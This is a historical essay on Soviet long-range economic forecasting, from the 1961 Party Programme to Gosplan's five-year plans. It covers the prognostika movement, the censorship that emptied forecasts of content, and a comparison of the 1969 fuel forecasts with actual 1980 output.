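Party leaders knew about the slowdown. When the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964, its members had papers stating that growth had halved in eight years, according to Artemov and Vodichev's *Economic Strategies in the "Khrushchev Decade"* (2024). By the party's own later account, the decline had begun in 1956, five years before the congress adopted the Programme. Artemov and Vodichev think the growth of the 1950s came from short-term factors that could not last as the economy became larger and more complicated. Bazarov had made a similar argument in 1926.

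Planners based many of the consumer figures on what they thought people should have, rather than on extrapolation. In planning papers from 1960, they used the teleological method of the 1920s, starting from "scientifically grounded norms" for what a person ought to eat and own and working back to the output required. The average citizen ate 32 kilograms of meat in 1958, or 38 per cent of the norm, and was to reach the full 85 kilograms by 1975. Fruit consumption was to rise from 10 kilograms a head to 106 by 1980.

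### Ideology and the missing trade-offs

Vodichev and Ablazhey believe that the conflict between ideology and economics did more damage than faulty extrapolation, because the leadership wanted more than the economy could deliver at once. It wanted consumption to rise quickly, military spending to stay very high and investment to keep growing by 10% a year. Forecasting all three together is hard even in theory. According to Vodichev and Ablazhey, the planners turned to ideology for help, and everyone set their doubts aside.

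The 1961 memorandum supports them on this point. The CIA analysts noticed that the party had firmly committed itself only to heavy industry, and had not said how it would divide the rest between consumers and the armed forces. On Khrushchev's own figures, heavy industry would grow about sevenfold and consumer goods about fivefold, so consumers would get a smaller share of industrial output, although he claimed their share would grow. According to Sergei Khrushchev, Soviet planners expected incomes in 1980 to be 75 per cent above American incomes of 1960. The analysts calculated that even if the party met every target, Soviet living standards in 1980 would be slightly more than half the American level of 1960.

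The armed forces took more of the economy than the Party could admit in the Programme. Artemov and Vodichev call the explosive growth of military spending around 1960 the root cause of the slowdown. Weapons designers, arms factories and commanders drew up the defence programmes together, and the Defence Council approved them with almost no checking. In 1964 members of the Presidium complained that they had no idea what was going on in the arms industry. These members had an interest in blaming Khrushchev, and historians still can't say within a factor of two what share of the economy the military used. But if the complaint was even partly true, the men who approved a twenty-year forecast of Soviet consumption did not know how much the military, the main competing use of resources, was taking.

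This explanation is convincing for farming and consumer goods, where the party promised results without changing the collective farms or the way it set priorities. It is less convincing for heavy industry, which had priority and still missed its target by a third.

### Was the Programme a forecast at all?

Fokin and colleagues describe the Programme as a social contract that the party imposed on itself, and they would object to scoring it as a prediction. Soviet leaders did not face elections and needed another way to persuade people that life would improve, so they published dated promises that citizens could check in kilograms of meat and square metres of housing. The promises were believable because the leaders could not revise the timetable later without admitting failure.

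Khrushchev often edited the draft as if he expected to be held to it. In the spring of 1961 he dictated 46 pages of changes and warned against promises that "we will not be able to keep". He crossed out "in the coming years" from a promise of longer paid holidays, and asked for more elastic wording where the academics had promised free housing in the 1970s. Yet he insisted on the claim that the country would pass the United States in output per head by 1970. The audience for that claim was partly foreign. The Soviet embassy's magazine for American readers, *USSR* (1961), printed a summary of the draft a month before the congress met, and CIA analysts expected the promises to impress people in poorer countries.

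In June he told a dozen or so colleagues behind closed doors that the figures were "a forecast, not concrete plans", as a reason not to raise them further. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea of a contract, because the public heard a promise and ministers and factory directors received production targets.

The contract theory explains well why the party published numbers and why it later found them so awkward, but not why the numbers were too high. A government that wants people to trust its promises should choose ones it expects to keep, and a fourfold increase in national income would have sounded impressive enough. Part of the explanation for the fivefold figure must still be that the slowdown was dismissed and that the two planning offices disagreed only about how optimistic to be.

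The contract also did not bind the people who controlled the money. In 1962 Khrushchev complained that steel had exceeded its plan while textiles had fallen short, and a year later he complained again that heavy industry was ahead of plan and light industry was behind.

### Retreat, and another promise in 1985

Khrushchev's successors could not openly disown a Programme that a party congress had adopted, so they gradually stopped talking about it, as Vodichev and Ablazhey describe. Their economic plans departed from it sooner. When Kosygin, by then prime minister, presented the five-year plan for 1966–70, he expected national income in 1970 to be 85 per cent above its 1960 level, according to Time's *Russia A Little Realism*. The Programme's average pace would have put it 124 per cent above. With Kosygin's figure for 1970, the economy would have had to grow by more than 10 per cent a year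 throughout the 1970s to reach the Programme's fivefold increase by 1980. Anyone in Gosplan could have done this calculation, so from then on the leadership was in effect planning for the Programme to fail.

The plan for 1976–80, announced in December 1975, lowered nearly every growth target again. A newspaper report, *Russians lower economic aims*, called it "spartan" and said it did not promise consumers much improvement. In February 1981, after the deadline had passed and more than sixteen years after Khrushchev's removal, Brezhnev proposed that the party revise the Programme. According to another press report, *Kremlin efficiency call*, he did not mention the pledge to leave the United States far behind, but made clear that he disapproved of such specific forecasts. The congress passed a resolution on redrafting the Programme, which the CPSU (the Communist Party of the Soviet Union) published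 with its documents. The new edition, adopted in 1986, gave no date for communism.

In the autumn of 1985, Gorbachev's new leadership published another set of long-range targets, under which national income would almost double in the fifteen years to 2000. A full doubling would require growth of 4.7 per cent a year, well below the 8.4 per cent of 1961, and this time nobody promised to overtake America by a fixed date.

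Compared with recent growth, though, the 1985 forecast was bolder than the 1961 one. Official national income had grown by about 4.5 per cent a year in the 1970s but by only 3.2 per cent a year from 1981 to 1985. At 3.2 per cent, it would have been about 60 per cent higher by 2000. The planners of 1961 had seen a decade of growth faster than they were promising, whereas those of 1985 were counting on growth to speed up by almost half, mainly through new technology and better management. This may have been a sensible target, since the new leaders wanted to shake up the ministries and had good reason to ask for more than the trend. But as a forecast it repeated the least defensible part of the 1961 error, the assumption that a slowdown lasting many years was about to end.

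Khanin (2021), in *Why the Attempt to Accelerate Scientific and Technical Progress Failed*, writes that many senior officials under Gorbachev frankly criticised the state of Soviet technology and planned measures to improve it, but that these changed little. Official output was falling by 1990, and the Soviet Union broke up the following year, nine years before the forecast period ended.

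## What happened to the Soviet forecasting movement of the 1960s?

The Party Programme of 1961 also gave Soviet authors outside the planning offices an excuse to write about the future. Igor Bestuzhev-Lada recalls in *Futures Studies in the USSR (1966–1991) and in Russia (1991–1999)* that in the early 1960s they could publish such books only as commentaries on the Programme, and had to hint at anything else. Bestuzhev-Lada, a historian and sociologist, wrote several of these books under a pseudonym. In 1967 the authorities let him publish under his full name. By then he was a leader of a movement to make forecasting a science called prognostika.

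His memoir of the movement is the fullest account by an insider, and later writers have relied on it heavily. *Futures Studies in the European Ex Socialist Countries* (Nováky, Ramba Varga and Kalas Kőszegi, 2001) published it alongside invited studies of nine other countries, with only slight corrections to the contributions. Nobody checked his figures against an archive, and he was writing about his own career and opponents.

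### The boom after 1966

In 1966 a party congress resolved to add social questions to economic planning and to give planning a "scientific base". According to Bestuzhev-Lada, the response surprised the leadership. Scientists and students adopted the slogan of "scientific and technical forecasting". The slogan was cautious, because forecasts about things like machine tools did not intrude on "scientific communism", the official doctrine about where society was heading.

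By the end of the decade, he writes, about a thousand research institutes, large factories and government offices had set up forecasting units. The movement's leaders counted at least 4,000 active participants, more than 800 of them in Moscow, and ten times as many students and others who came to listen. Congresses of over a thousand people met almost every year. Although the state forbade independent periodicals, the movement published 14 issues of its own monthly journal, *Voprosy prognozirovaniya* ("Problems of Forecasting"), before the crackdown.

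These are the organisers' own numbers, and Bestuzhev-Lada does not explain what counted as a unit, but some outside evidence supports the scale. *Tulevaisuudentutkimus Neuvostoliitossa* (Kortelainen, 2024), a Finnish literature review, cites the historian Guth's figure of at least 3,000 Soviet publications on forecasting by the mid-1970s. Bestuzhev-Lada counts just over 500 scholarly books between 1966 and 1991. The two counts are compatible if Guth's includes articles and conference papers.

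About two-thirds of the units and publications dealt with science and engineering, nearly a quarter with the economy and a tenth with town planning. Sociology, which was Bestuzhev-Lada's field, had about one per cent, as did politics, health and the environment.

By his own account, Bestuzhev-Lada nearly got an institute of his own. In September 1967, he said, the Academy's vice-president for social sciences, Rumyantsev, called him in and described a plan for three linked institutes with 74 posts each. One would study society, one would study public opinion, and Bestuzhev-Lada would run the third, for social planning and forecasting. In *The Institute of Concrete Social Research of the USSR Academy of Sciences, 1968–1972*, Pugacheva used party archives and interviews to reconstruct how Soviet sociology got its first institute. She found papers showing that Rumyantsev did campaign for a public-opinion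 institute, and she treats them as indirect confirmation of the rest of the story.

In June 1968 the Academy founded a single institute instead. About fifteen people there expected to head a section, and half the units went to political scientists. Bestuzhev-Lada got one of the smallest kinds of project, with three to five staff, to forecast what young people would want from life. So ordinary competition for posts had reduced social forecasting from a planned institute to a handful of people before the crackdown began.

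Pugacheva also complicates his picture of scientists fighting Marxist dogmatists, noting that some of the country's most orthodox philosophers wanted the new institute. In November 1965 one of them, Mitin, told the party's ideological commission that the Soviet Union was lagging behind the United States, which he said spent over 250 million dollars a year on sociological research and employed 25,000 sociologists.

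### The crackdown of 1969–71

In August 1968 Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia to end the reforms known as the Prague Spring. Bestuzhev-Lada writes that the frightened Soviet authorities began to reverse their own reforms in 1969 and "smashed" the social sciences in 1970 and 1971. Hundreds of scientists who had protested the invasion lost their jobs. The authorities also forbade them to publish, lecture to students, or have contact with colleagues in other cities and countries.

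He calls this "home arrest", by which he seems to mean a ban on professional life rather than confinement. For some of his colleagues it lasted up to twenty years, until 1991. His own ban lasted a year and a half. It must have begun after the summer of 1970, since he was free that year to attend a world congress of sociologists in Bulgaria, where the delegates elected him president of a new committee on futurology. Tardov, another leader of the movement, also received a ban. Rumyantsev lost the vice-presidency of the Academy.

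By this account, the authorities punished most of these people for protesting rather than for anything they had predicted. In *The future as an intellectual technology in the Soviet Union*, Rindzevičiūtė describes a case that fits this pattern. Shchedrovitskii, a philosopher who studied how organisations set goals, signed a letter in 1968 supporting two dissidents. In March 1969 he lost his party membership and his job at a design institute, and the publication of his books on design methods was disrupted. The crackdown is therefore weak evidence that the authorities punished gloomy forecasts. It may still have discouraged such forecasts, because forecasters who kept their jobs had seen how easily a colleague could lose the right to publish.

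The movement itself recovered. From about 1974, a hundred or more people met for seminars in a loft at the Moscow Aviation Institute. The authorities neither permitted nor banned these seminars. In 1976 the forecasters obtained an official commission within the national union of scientific and engineering societies, and by the 1980s their congresses again drew a thousand people. Many of them also worked for the state forecasting system begun in 1972. This time, though, the state paid for their travel and printing, and the organisation fell apart between 1988 and 1991.

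### What the censors let through

Nearly all of the 500 books explained how to forecast, and very few contained actual forecasts. While the crackdown was under way, Kaspin and Lisichkin (1971) worked on the subject's vocabulary in *Concerning the Creation of a Short Dictionary of Forecasting Terms*. Defining the word "forecast" was safe because it didn't require anyone to predict what the Soviet Union would be like in 1990. Their paper appeared in a volume from Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, and the US Air Force had it translated in 1974.

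The same was true in the universities. Bestuzhev-Lada writes that the central libraries hold hundreds, perhaps thousands, of dissertations on forecasting, none of which contains a concrete forecast. Even so, hostile examiners rejected nearly one in ten of those submitted for the higher doctorate.

Authors who wanted to publish actual predictions presented them as "criticism of bourgeois futurology" (futurology was the Western name for the field). They published dozens of books and hundreds of articles this way. The censors required that a book cast no doubt on the future of the Soviet Union and its allies, and that it portray capitalism as dying and Western forecasters as incompetent.

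The same rules applied to translations. Soviet readers could buy Western textbooks on forecasting methods, such as those by Jantsch and Martino. But the work of Donella and Dennis Meadows, whose computer model showed the world economy running into limits on resources and pollution, did not appear in Russian until the 1990s. The state printed Russian translations of Herman Kahn's *The Year 2000* and Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* as top-secret documents for senior officials.

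According to Pugacheva, Fedoseev, a vice-president of the Academy, also used his role as a public critic of "bourgeois sociology" to get Western books summarised, translated and duplicated for Soviet scholars. Kortelainen reports that in forecasting, too, Russian readers learned about game theory, trend calculation and the Delphi method under the cover of criticism. In the Delphi method, experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

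The limits on what Soviet authors could say did shift. When *The Limits to Growth*, a report based on the Meadowses' model, came out in 1972, Soviet writers dismissed it as a description of capitalism's problems. After a similar American government report, *Global 2000*, they generally accepted that many such problems affected socialist countries too, at least to some degree. Guth, whom Kortelainen summarises, finds that sceptical views dominated Soviet writing about the future by the early 1980s. Writers dwelt on the arms race, pollution, overpopulation and poverty, though they still relied on technology to solve these problems. An author could therefore publish bad news about the whole planet, but it was much harder to publish a forecast of what pollution would do to one Soviet region by 1995.

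Bestuzhev-Lada says that his book *The World of Our Tomorrow* was one of only three or four Soviet books with more or less concrete forecasts, and that he phrased his to avoid raising awkward problems. Publishers in West Germany, France, Denmark and several socialist countries issued it first. Soviet magazines had printed almost all of its chapters by 1985, but the book did not come out in Russian until 1986.

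### Six projects, in the file and in print

Between 1969 and 1991 Bestuzhev-Lada's group at the sociology institute completed six large projects. Each one ended with a confidential report to the science department of the party's Central Committee and a book in Russian. He describes what the group worked out and what reached the reader:

| Project | What the group worked out | What the book contained |
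|---|---|---|
| Forecasting in sociological research, 1969–78 | Estimates of changes in people's needs, social structure and use of time | Only the most general trends |
| Social needs of youth, 1969–78 | Forecasts, and a survey of what young people themselves expected | Almost none of the forecasts or the answers |
| Indicators of the Soviet way of life, 1976–80 | A theory of social indicators, and forecasts | The forecasts survived only in confidential reports |
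| Exploratory social forecasting, 1981–84 | Expected changes in work, family life, education and culture | Generalities |
| Normative social forecasting, 1984–87 | Desirable changes in the same fields, and in health and the environment | A heavily cut version |
| Social innovations, 1987–90 | Forecasts of radical change in work, government, schools, crime and drinking | A book in 1993, without the most radical ideas |

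Exploratory forecasts follow present trends, as the genetic planners of the 1920s did, and normative forecasts work back from a goal, as the teleological planners did. The censors apparently cut both kinds, so they were doing more than protecting the plan from pessimists. A normative forecast of how Soviet schools or public administration ought to change implied that something was already wrong with them.

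If Bestuzhev-Lada is right, the third project is a clear case of suppression, since somebody removed every forecast from a finished book while the Central Committee received them in confidence. But he quotes no figures from the six reports, so a reader cannot tell whether the secret forecasts were gloomier than the published generalities or whether they turned out to be accurate. Comparing the reports with the six books would be the direct test, if the reports survive in the Central Committee's files.

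Some of the failures had causes other than censorship. In the youth project, the group had hoped that young people would give less conventional answers than their elders, but people of every age imagined the future as much like the present. Bestuzhev-Lada also says that the institute's managers "stole" the posts that the Communist youth league had paid for, and that other people had to do the work. The sixth book came out in 1993, two years after the date he gives for the end of Soviet censorship. Unless the authors had settled its contents before censorship ended, they or a publisher may have removed the radical passages.

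### How a finding disappeared before it reached a censor

Bestuzhev-Lada argues that a Soviet official who raised a problem had to present its solution at the same time, and that a specific functionary was then responsible for the solution and faced punishment if it failed. Forecasts often reveal problems that nobody in authority knows how to solve. Officials took such forecasts as accusations and called them anti-Soviet propaganda, and forecasters wrote with that in mind.

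Most of their work consisted of secret technical forecasts "for confidential use only". He thinks the country produced tens of thousands of these in 25 years. The forecaster softened each paper first, then his head of department "corrected" it with his own superior in mind, and several layers of management above did the same. People still discussed real estimates and data at working meetings, but anyone in the room might denounce a speaker, and the authorities quickly stopped anyone who took liberties. The published books came last and contained methods and generalities.

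Suppose an engineer in 1975 calculates that a mining region will lack a fifth of the drinking water it needs by 1990. He writes that "a shortage is possible". His head of department changes this to "water supply will require attention", and the ministry changes it to a promise to improve the water supply further. The shortage is no longer in the forecast, though no one has lied or banned anything.

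Optimistic drift makes a forecast too high, but the forecast still contains a number that can be checked against the outcome. In Bestuzhev-Lada's account, forecasts lost their numbers and became what he calls "froth". A vague forecast protects everyone who signed it, because nobody can later show that it was wrong. A historian who counts how often Soviet forecasts were too high will miss the vague ones, which may well be the majority.

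Expert surveys had a related difficulty. Bestuzhev-Lada developed a Soviet version of the Delphi method in the 1970s. The method depends on anonymity, which lets junior experts contradict senior ones. Kortelainen, following a study by Rindzevičiūtė, notes that hardly any Soviet expert would have trusted that the answers would stay anonymous. The organisers could not have told from the results whether the experts agreed or were just being careful.

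### How far to trust the witness

Some of Bestuzhev-Lada's claims conflict with other evidence. He puts 20,000 to 30,000 people in the state forecasting system of the 1970s, while Kortelainen cites Guth's estimate of 800 to 2,000 scientists and researchers. He may be counting clerks who did some of the drafting, but the gap is a reason to treat his figure of a thousand units as rough. He also says that he could not take part in international futurist organisations until 1984 because he lacked official permission. But in a preface to the same book by Nováky and colleagues, the Italian sociologist Eleonora Masini, a friend of his, remembers him attending all the meetings of the World Futures Studies Federation, which dates from 1973.

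A larger problem is that he generalises from sociology. He says that social forecasting was much riskier than forecasting in technology, economics or town planning, and that other groups like his soon disappeared. Yet he is "sure" that dozens of the hundreds of forecasting units had similar experiences. An engineer forecasting turbine efficiency for 1990 risked less by giving an honest number than a sociologist forecasting alcoholism did. Kortelainen reports that Soviet sociologists preferred statistical methods because these were safer, since nobody regarded mathematics as political.

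Bestuzhev-Lada's central claim, that censorship emptied published forecasts of their content, has good support. Guth also found that Soviet publications mostly described methods and seldom included their authors' predictions. According to Kortelainen, Rindzevičiūtė found that even in the late 1980s, when sociologists were studying alcoholism and drug use, official social forecasts never showed any disturbing change. Much of the rest of Kortelainen's review is taken from Bestuzhev-Lada, so agreement between the two is often not independent confirmation.

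### Did the movement achieve anything?

Bestuzhev-Lada thinks forecasting and totalitarian rule are incompatible in principle. He thinks all forecasting after the crackdown was imitation, even in East Germany and Bulgaria, where the state forecasting services were stronger than the Soviet Union's.

Rindzevičiūtė argues instead that forecasting weakened the regime from within over time, because it showed how much policy depended on informal bargaining between Gosplan and the managers of industry. The party recognised one future, communism, and a plan for getting there, while a forecaster has to consider several possible futures and admit that nobody knows which will happen. In her account, the government gave official standing to people whose methods assumed uncertainty when it adopted forecasting. Secrecy rules kept them from getting the statistics they needed from other branches of the economy,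 which made their forecasts technically flawed and gave them grounds to criticise the secrecy. They also sent the government secret reports with bleak forecasts for the economy, natural resources and the environment.

The two accounts conflict over what the secret reports contained. If several layers of frightened managers had removed the substance from every report, there would have been no bleak forecasts for the government to read. The conflict is smaller if she is right about resources and technology and he is right about society, and his own testimony suggests this. He writes that many technological forecasts revealed a serious crisis developing in the Soviet Union, and that politicians took no interest. This supports her account and is hard to reconcile with his claim that concrete findings always disappeared.

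Rindzevičiūtė's claim that the forecasts eroded the regime is harder to establish. Her most detailed evidence concerns Shchedrovitskii, who ran group exercises for managers and had no interest in describing the future. In August 1979 he spent nine days in a village in the Urals with local administrators, working on the region's poor supply of consumer goods. A participant recalled how strange it was to be asked for their own goals after years of promising to carry out the party's plan. The group replaced the aim of fixing the supply with a new one, a programme of research that might help to fix it later. Rindzevičiūtė takes the episode as a sign that the party was losing its monopoly on setting goals. A sceptic could reply that answering a shortage with a research proposal was nothing new in Soviet administration.

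In her later work *The Unlikely Revolutionaries*, Rindzevičiūtė (2019) objects to the sceptic's standard, arguing that historians should not judge Soviet experts only by the decisions they can be shown to have influenced. Scientists who modelled decisions and complex systems taught officials to think of government as constant adjustment to a changing world, with limits on what the centre could control. She regards this as a gradual liberalisation. In *The Will to Predict*, Rindzevičiūtė (2023) also describes the pressure these scientists were under, including extreme politicisation and a great imbalance of power between them and the state.

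She may be right about this slow change in thinking, but it would not have helped a leader in 1975 who needed to know how much oil or housing the country would have in 1990. To be useful for that, a forecast had to contain a definite finding, and someone with authority had to read it. Bestuzhev-Lada concedes that no futurist anywhere foresaw the end of the Soviet Union, and that includes the people who wrote the secret reports.

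## Did Gosplan use the long-range forecasts it received after 1965?

In August 1972 the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers ordered work to begin on a five-year plan for 1976–80 and a perspective plan reaching to 1990. Scientists were to supply a forecast as the basis for both. This forecast became the Comprehensive Programme, and scientists were still delivering new editions to Gosplan in 1988. There is good evidence of how they wrote it, but much less of what Gosplan did with it.

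### How scientists wrote the Comprehensive Programme

*The Lost Experience of Forecasting and Strategic Planning of Science and Technology Development* (Semenov, 2026) describes the procedure from the Programme's own volumes. The Academy of Sciences and the State Committee for Science and Technology, the government office for research policy, jointly prepared four editions. These covered 1976–90, 1981–2000, 1986–2005 and 1991–2010. The Soviet Union broke up before anyone could start applying the fourth.

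A scientific council set up by the two bodies supervised all the work. The fourth edition had five parts, on basic science, technology in the economy, social and economic problems, the regions, and the world economy. For each part the council appointed a commission and a lead institute, which brought in other institutes. About fifty further commissions, each responsible for one problem or region, wrote the appendices. Some 3,000 scientists and specialists produced about 60 slim volumes, or roughly 6,000 pages. The work also led to a new institute in the 1980s, when, according to Bestuzhev-Lada, several departments of the Central Economic-Mathematical Institute in Moscow became a separate Institute of Economic Forecasting, with a journal that summarised whatever the commissions had not kept secret.

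A 1982 textbook for economics students described how the Programme was supposed to lead to a plan. Specialists would forecast individual fields of technology, combine these forecasts into a comprehensive one, and then design programmes to solve particular problems. The textbook stressed that the result was not a state plan, "only a step in its justification". A decree of July 1979 made the Programme the compulsory first stage of every perspective plan. It had to be delivered at least two years before the next five-year plan began, so the edition for the period beginning in 1986 was due by the end of 1983. Gosplan then had to draw up ten-year guidelines, with annual figures for the first five years, and derive the five-year plan from them.

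Every volume of the Programme carried the stamp "for official use", from the first draft onwards. Semenov admires the Programme, but he thinks this restriction greatly reduced its value, because it kept the findings from a million researchers, a million engineers and most managers. It must also have made mistakes harder to catch, since an engineer who could have seen that the forecast for his own field was wrong usually would not have read it.

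The fourth edition was written during Gorbachev's reforms and allowed for some uncertainty. It set out two main variants, one favouring investment and the other living standards. It forecast that the first stage, devoted to saving labour, fuel and materials, would last five to ten years, depending on how energetically the government pursued reform. But it also said that the variant favouring living standards had practically no realistic alternative. The Soviet Union ceased to exist three years later, and Semenov notes that the edition had apparently not counted the country's collapse as a realistic alternative.

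### Serious science or requests for money?

Semenov judges the Programme favourably overall. He thinks it was not produced for show, because the party and government wanted it and well-qualified people calculated several variants and the resources each would need. He blames its faults mainly on secrecy and on an administrative-command system that had no place for public discussion. He is also trying to persuade the present Russian government, whose recent technology strategies he considers shallow by comparison.

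He says the state had a working mechanism for bringing the forecast into its decisions. But in his survey of the literature, he found no publication on what Gosplan's staff did once they received the Programme. His evidence that Gosplan used it therefore consists mostly of decrees ordering Gosplan to do so.

Bestuzhev-Lada, who temporarily lost the right to publish in the crackdown of 1969–71, says Gosplan ignored the forecasts. He describes more than fifty commissions, each made up of 30 to 70 directors and senior officials whose subordinates wrote the drafts. He calls their work "quasi-forecasting" because, in his account, every commission used its forecast to ask for more money for its own branch over the next twenty years. He says Gosplan instead planned "from the achieved level", starting from past results and choosing figures that would look good, and that Kremlin leaders then ignored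 Gosplan's plans.

Bestuzhev-Lada's total of 20,000 to 30,000 people probably includes the members' subordinates, because fifty commissions of 30 to 70 members would have had only 1,500 to 3,500 members in all. Semenov's figure of 3,000 falls within that range, so the two men seem to be describing the same organisation. Semenov calls its members leading specialists and Bestuzhev-Lada calls them bureaucrats, but the director of a large Soviet institute could easily have been both.

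Their disagreement over money is harder to settle. Any commission that forecast the spread of computers, for example, had to estimate the investment required, and on paper a careful estimate looks much like a bid for funds. One could tell them apart by adding up what all the commissions wanted for 1990 and comparing the total with what the country could afford. Neither author gives such a total or compares any forecast in the Programme with what happened.

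Bestuzhev-Lada's figures should be treated with caution. He says the arms race took 88 kopecks of every rouble of national income. In a confidential 1976 working paper, NATO's Economic Committee put defence at 11 to 13 per cent of Soviet national product, and differences of definition cannot explain a gap that wide. His claim that Gosplan was irrelevant does have some support, however. *Development of a Strategy for the Development of the Fuel Industry* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2026) cites the economist Yaremenko, who called Gosplan's figures stage props because the ministries and the heads of the defence industry made the real decisions.

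The fate of the first edition also supports him, and this evidence does not depend on his memory. Scientists wrote that edition mainly for the fifteen-year perspective plan of 1976–90, which was never completed. According to Kushnirsky, work on the plan stopped after 1973. Gosplan could still have consulted the forecast for its five-year plan.

### What happened to Kushnirsky's models

Kushnirsky saw the same problem from inside one of Gosplan's institutes. From 1969 his team built statistical models to forecast the main planning figures for 1971–75, 1976–80 and the whole period to 1990. The most practical models covered national income, employment, capital stock, investment, and the output of industry, farming, construction, transport, trade and services. The team made models for the whole country and for Ukraine, Belorussia, Latvia and Georgia, using data from local planners.

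He writes that Gosplan never put any model's results directly into a plan, though its officials could consider them when setting targets. Handing over the results was "always crucial and even potentially dangerous for researchers", who could lose their jobs if Gosplan rejected the work. He adds that in the cases he remembers the research was very poor. His testimony is therefore weaker evidence that researchers were punished for bad news than it first appears, but a researcher with an unwelcome forecast could not be sure in advance that Gosplan would judge it only on quality.

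Some of the obstacles were technical. Gosplan estimated national output by multiplying the workforce by expected output per worker. Western economists, and Soviet researchers like Kushnirsky, also used equations in which output depends on both labour and capital. Planners could not use these equations directly because Marxist theory treats labour as the only source of new value, so they counted capital as one of the things that raise a worker's productivity. They also had to assume that productivity would grow, even when they doubted it, for the sake of the plan's "mobilizing effect". For example, if the workforce was going to grow by 1 per cent and productivity by 3 per cent, an honest forecast was output growth of about 4 per cent. If planners had to assume productivity growth of 5 per cent instead, the forecast rose to about 6 per cent.

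The planners also had good reasons for scepticism. Kushnirsky thought most of them were well qualified, and he disagreed with the common view that they were too conservative for mathematics. Planners had to decide who would get which metal and fuel, and a forecast of national income did not help them do that. The research institutes also worked in isolation. Of the institutes connected with Gosplan, only its computer centre had privileged access to its information.

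In a trial in 1972 and 1973, Gosplan tried to use input-output tables, which show how much each industry needs from every other industry to make one unit of its product. It asked the ministries to work out these ratios for the plan to 1990. The ministries' institutes divided the supplies each ministry was requesting by the output it hoped for. If a ministry requested 20 tons of steel and hoped to make 100 machines, the "technological" ratio was 0.2 tons per machine, regardless of how much steel a machine really needed. When Gosplan changed the target, the institutes had to start again. Gosplan judged the project largely a failure.

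Official records of success are weak evidence that Gosplan used a planning method. In the late 1960s the government ordered ministries to adopt network planning, a method of scheduling large projects as a chart of linked tasks. Kushnirsky's group drew a chart of more than 5,000 steps for preparing the Ukrainian plan, but the planners fell behind the schedule and stopped following it. Kushnirsky still received a document certifying that the experiment had succeeded, and the Ukrainian Gosplan never used the method again.

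Forecasters could not get around Gosplan by publishing their work either. While the leadership was considering the guidelines for 1976–80, a censor told Kushnirsky that he could not publish forecasts for the whole economy. He later received permission, on condition that no forecast went beyond 1980 or contradicted the approved figures. The published forecasts therefore agreed with the plan, as the censors required.

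### Planning from the achieved level

Gosplan preferred extending past growth rates to using forecasts. Suppose a coalfield produced 40 million tons in 1975 and its output has been rising by 4 per cent a year. Planners add another 4 per cent and set a target of 41.6 million tons for 1976. A geologist who has studied the seams expects 41 million tons in 1976, a peak of 44 million in 1980 and a fall to 38 million by 1990. The two figures for 1976 differ by only 0.6 million tons, a gap that a minister might hope to close with a little extra effort. But adding 4 per cent every year until 1990 gives 72 million tons, almost twice the geologist's figure.

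In 1976 the planners can manage without the geologist's forecast. When output starts to fall after 1980, they take the latest result as the new achieved level and plan from that. The forecast would be most useful in 1976, while there is still time to open another coalfield, but planning from the latest result seems to be working then.

Basing targets on past output also affected that output. If the manager of the coalfield can produce 45 million tons and does so, his next target is 46.8 million. If he stops at 41.6 million, it is about 43.3 million. Kushnirsky reports the same problem with labour. In a series of experiments, the best known at Shchekino, enterprises showed they could meet their plans with far fewer workers. Most other enterprises were still reluctant to lay anyone off, because the authorities would take it as a sign of slack and raise their targets. Past output therefore partly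 reflected how much managers had chosen to reveal, which distorted forecasts from models fitted to it.

Gosplan's research institute spent years on a computerised system for calculating how much material each product should require, but it was cut off from the factories, and planners went on using past consumption with a small reduction for efficiency. Kushnirsky thinks this "may be the only reasonable policy" in such conditions. For a one-year plan he is probably right, because next year's coal output usually resembles this year's and the planners had no better information that they could trust.

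### Targets and results, 1966–85

The five-year plans of the period show the same habit on a national scale. The table gives official figures for the growth of national income over each plan.

| Plan | Target (per cent) | Official result (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 38–41 | 41 |
| 1971–75 | 37–40 | 28 |
| 1976–80 | 26 | 21 |
| 1981–85 | 18–20 | 17 |

Party congresses approved the first two targets in 1966 and 1971. The target for 1976–80 is the annual rate of 4.7 per cent in NATO's paper, compounded over five years. The last result is official growth of 3.2 per cent a year, also compounded. The other figures are from Kushnirsky.

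From 1971 onwards, the planners set each target slightly below the previous result. After growth of 41 per cent they asked for 37 to 40, after 28 they asked for 26, and after 21 they asked for 18 to 20. Growth slowed by more than they allowed for, so they missed all three targets. The misses became smaller because the planners lowered their targets, but a forecaster who assumed that the slowdown would continue would have done better.

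Industry fits the pattern less well. Its output grew by 24 per cent in 1976–80, against a target of about 36, and the planners set a target of 26 to 28 per cent for 1981–85. The number of industrial workers, which had grown by 8 per cent in each of the two previous periods, was expected to grow by no more than 3 per cent. Each worker would therefore have had to produce about 23 per cent more (1.27/1.03), while productivity in the whole economy had risen by 17 per cent over the previous five years. The planners aimed for faster growth than in 1976–80 even though the coming labour shortage was one of the easiest things to forecast in the Soviet Union, since most of the workers of 1985 had been born by 1967.

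In 1976, NATO's economists called the new plan a step towards realism but doubted that the country could meet its main targets. They calculated that meeting them would require industrial productivity to grow almost three times as fast as in 1971–75. If productivity grew no faster than before, they expected national income to grow by 4 to 4.3 per cent a year. Officially reported growth was about 3.9 per cent.

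Gosplan's habit of revising targets hid some of the misses. The five-year plan had called for 320 billion cubic metres of natural gas in 1975. Planners lowered the target to 285 billion in the annual plan, and the industry produced 289 billion, which exceeded the annual target but was 10 per cent below the original one.

### Oil and gas

Fuel is the best case for checking a long-range forecast, because the archives contain the forecast itself. In November 1966 the government asked for a report on energy up to 1980. A group of 17 under the academician Melnikov wrote it, and in 1969 they revised it and extended it to 2000. They worked for the Academy of Sciences and the State Committee for Science and Technology, the same two bodies that would later run the Comprehensive Programme, and this report too was for official use only. Bodrova and Kalinov found it in the files of the Central Committee's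 staff. Its main figures for 1980 can be set against approximate results, calculated from NATO's and Kushnirsky's data:

| Fuel | Forecast for 1980, made in 1969 | Output in 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil (million tons) | 570–600 | about 600 |
| Natural gas (billion cubic metres) | 500–550 | about 435 |
| Coal (million tons) | 725–775 | about 716 |

Bodrova and Kalinov write that the forecasts of the late 1960s did not come true. That is correct for gas and narrowly correct for coal, but the oil forecast for 1980 was very accurate. It was also bold, since output had to almost double from 309 million tons in 1968.

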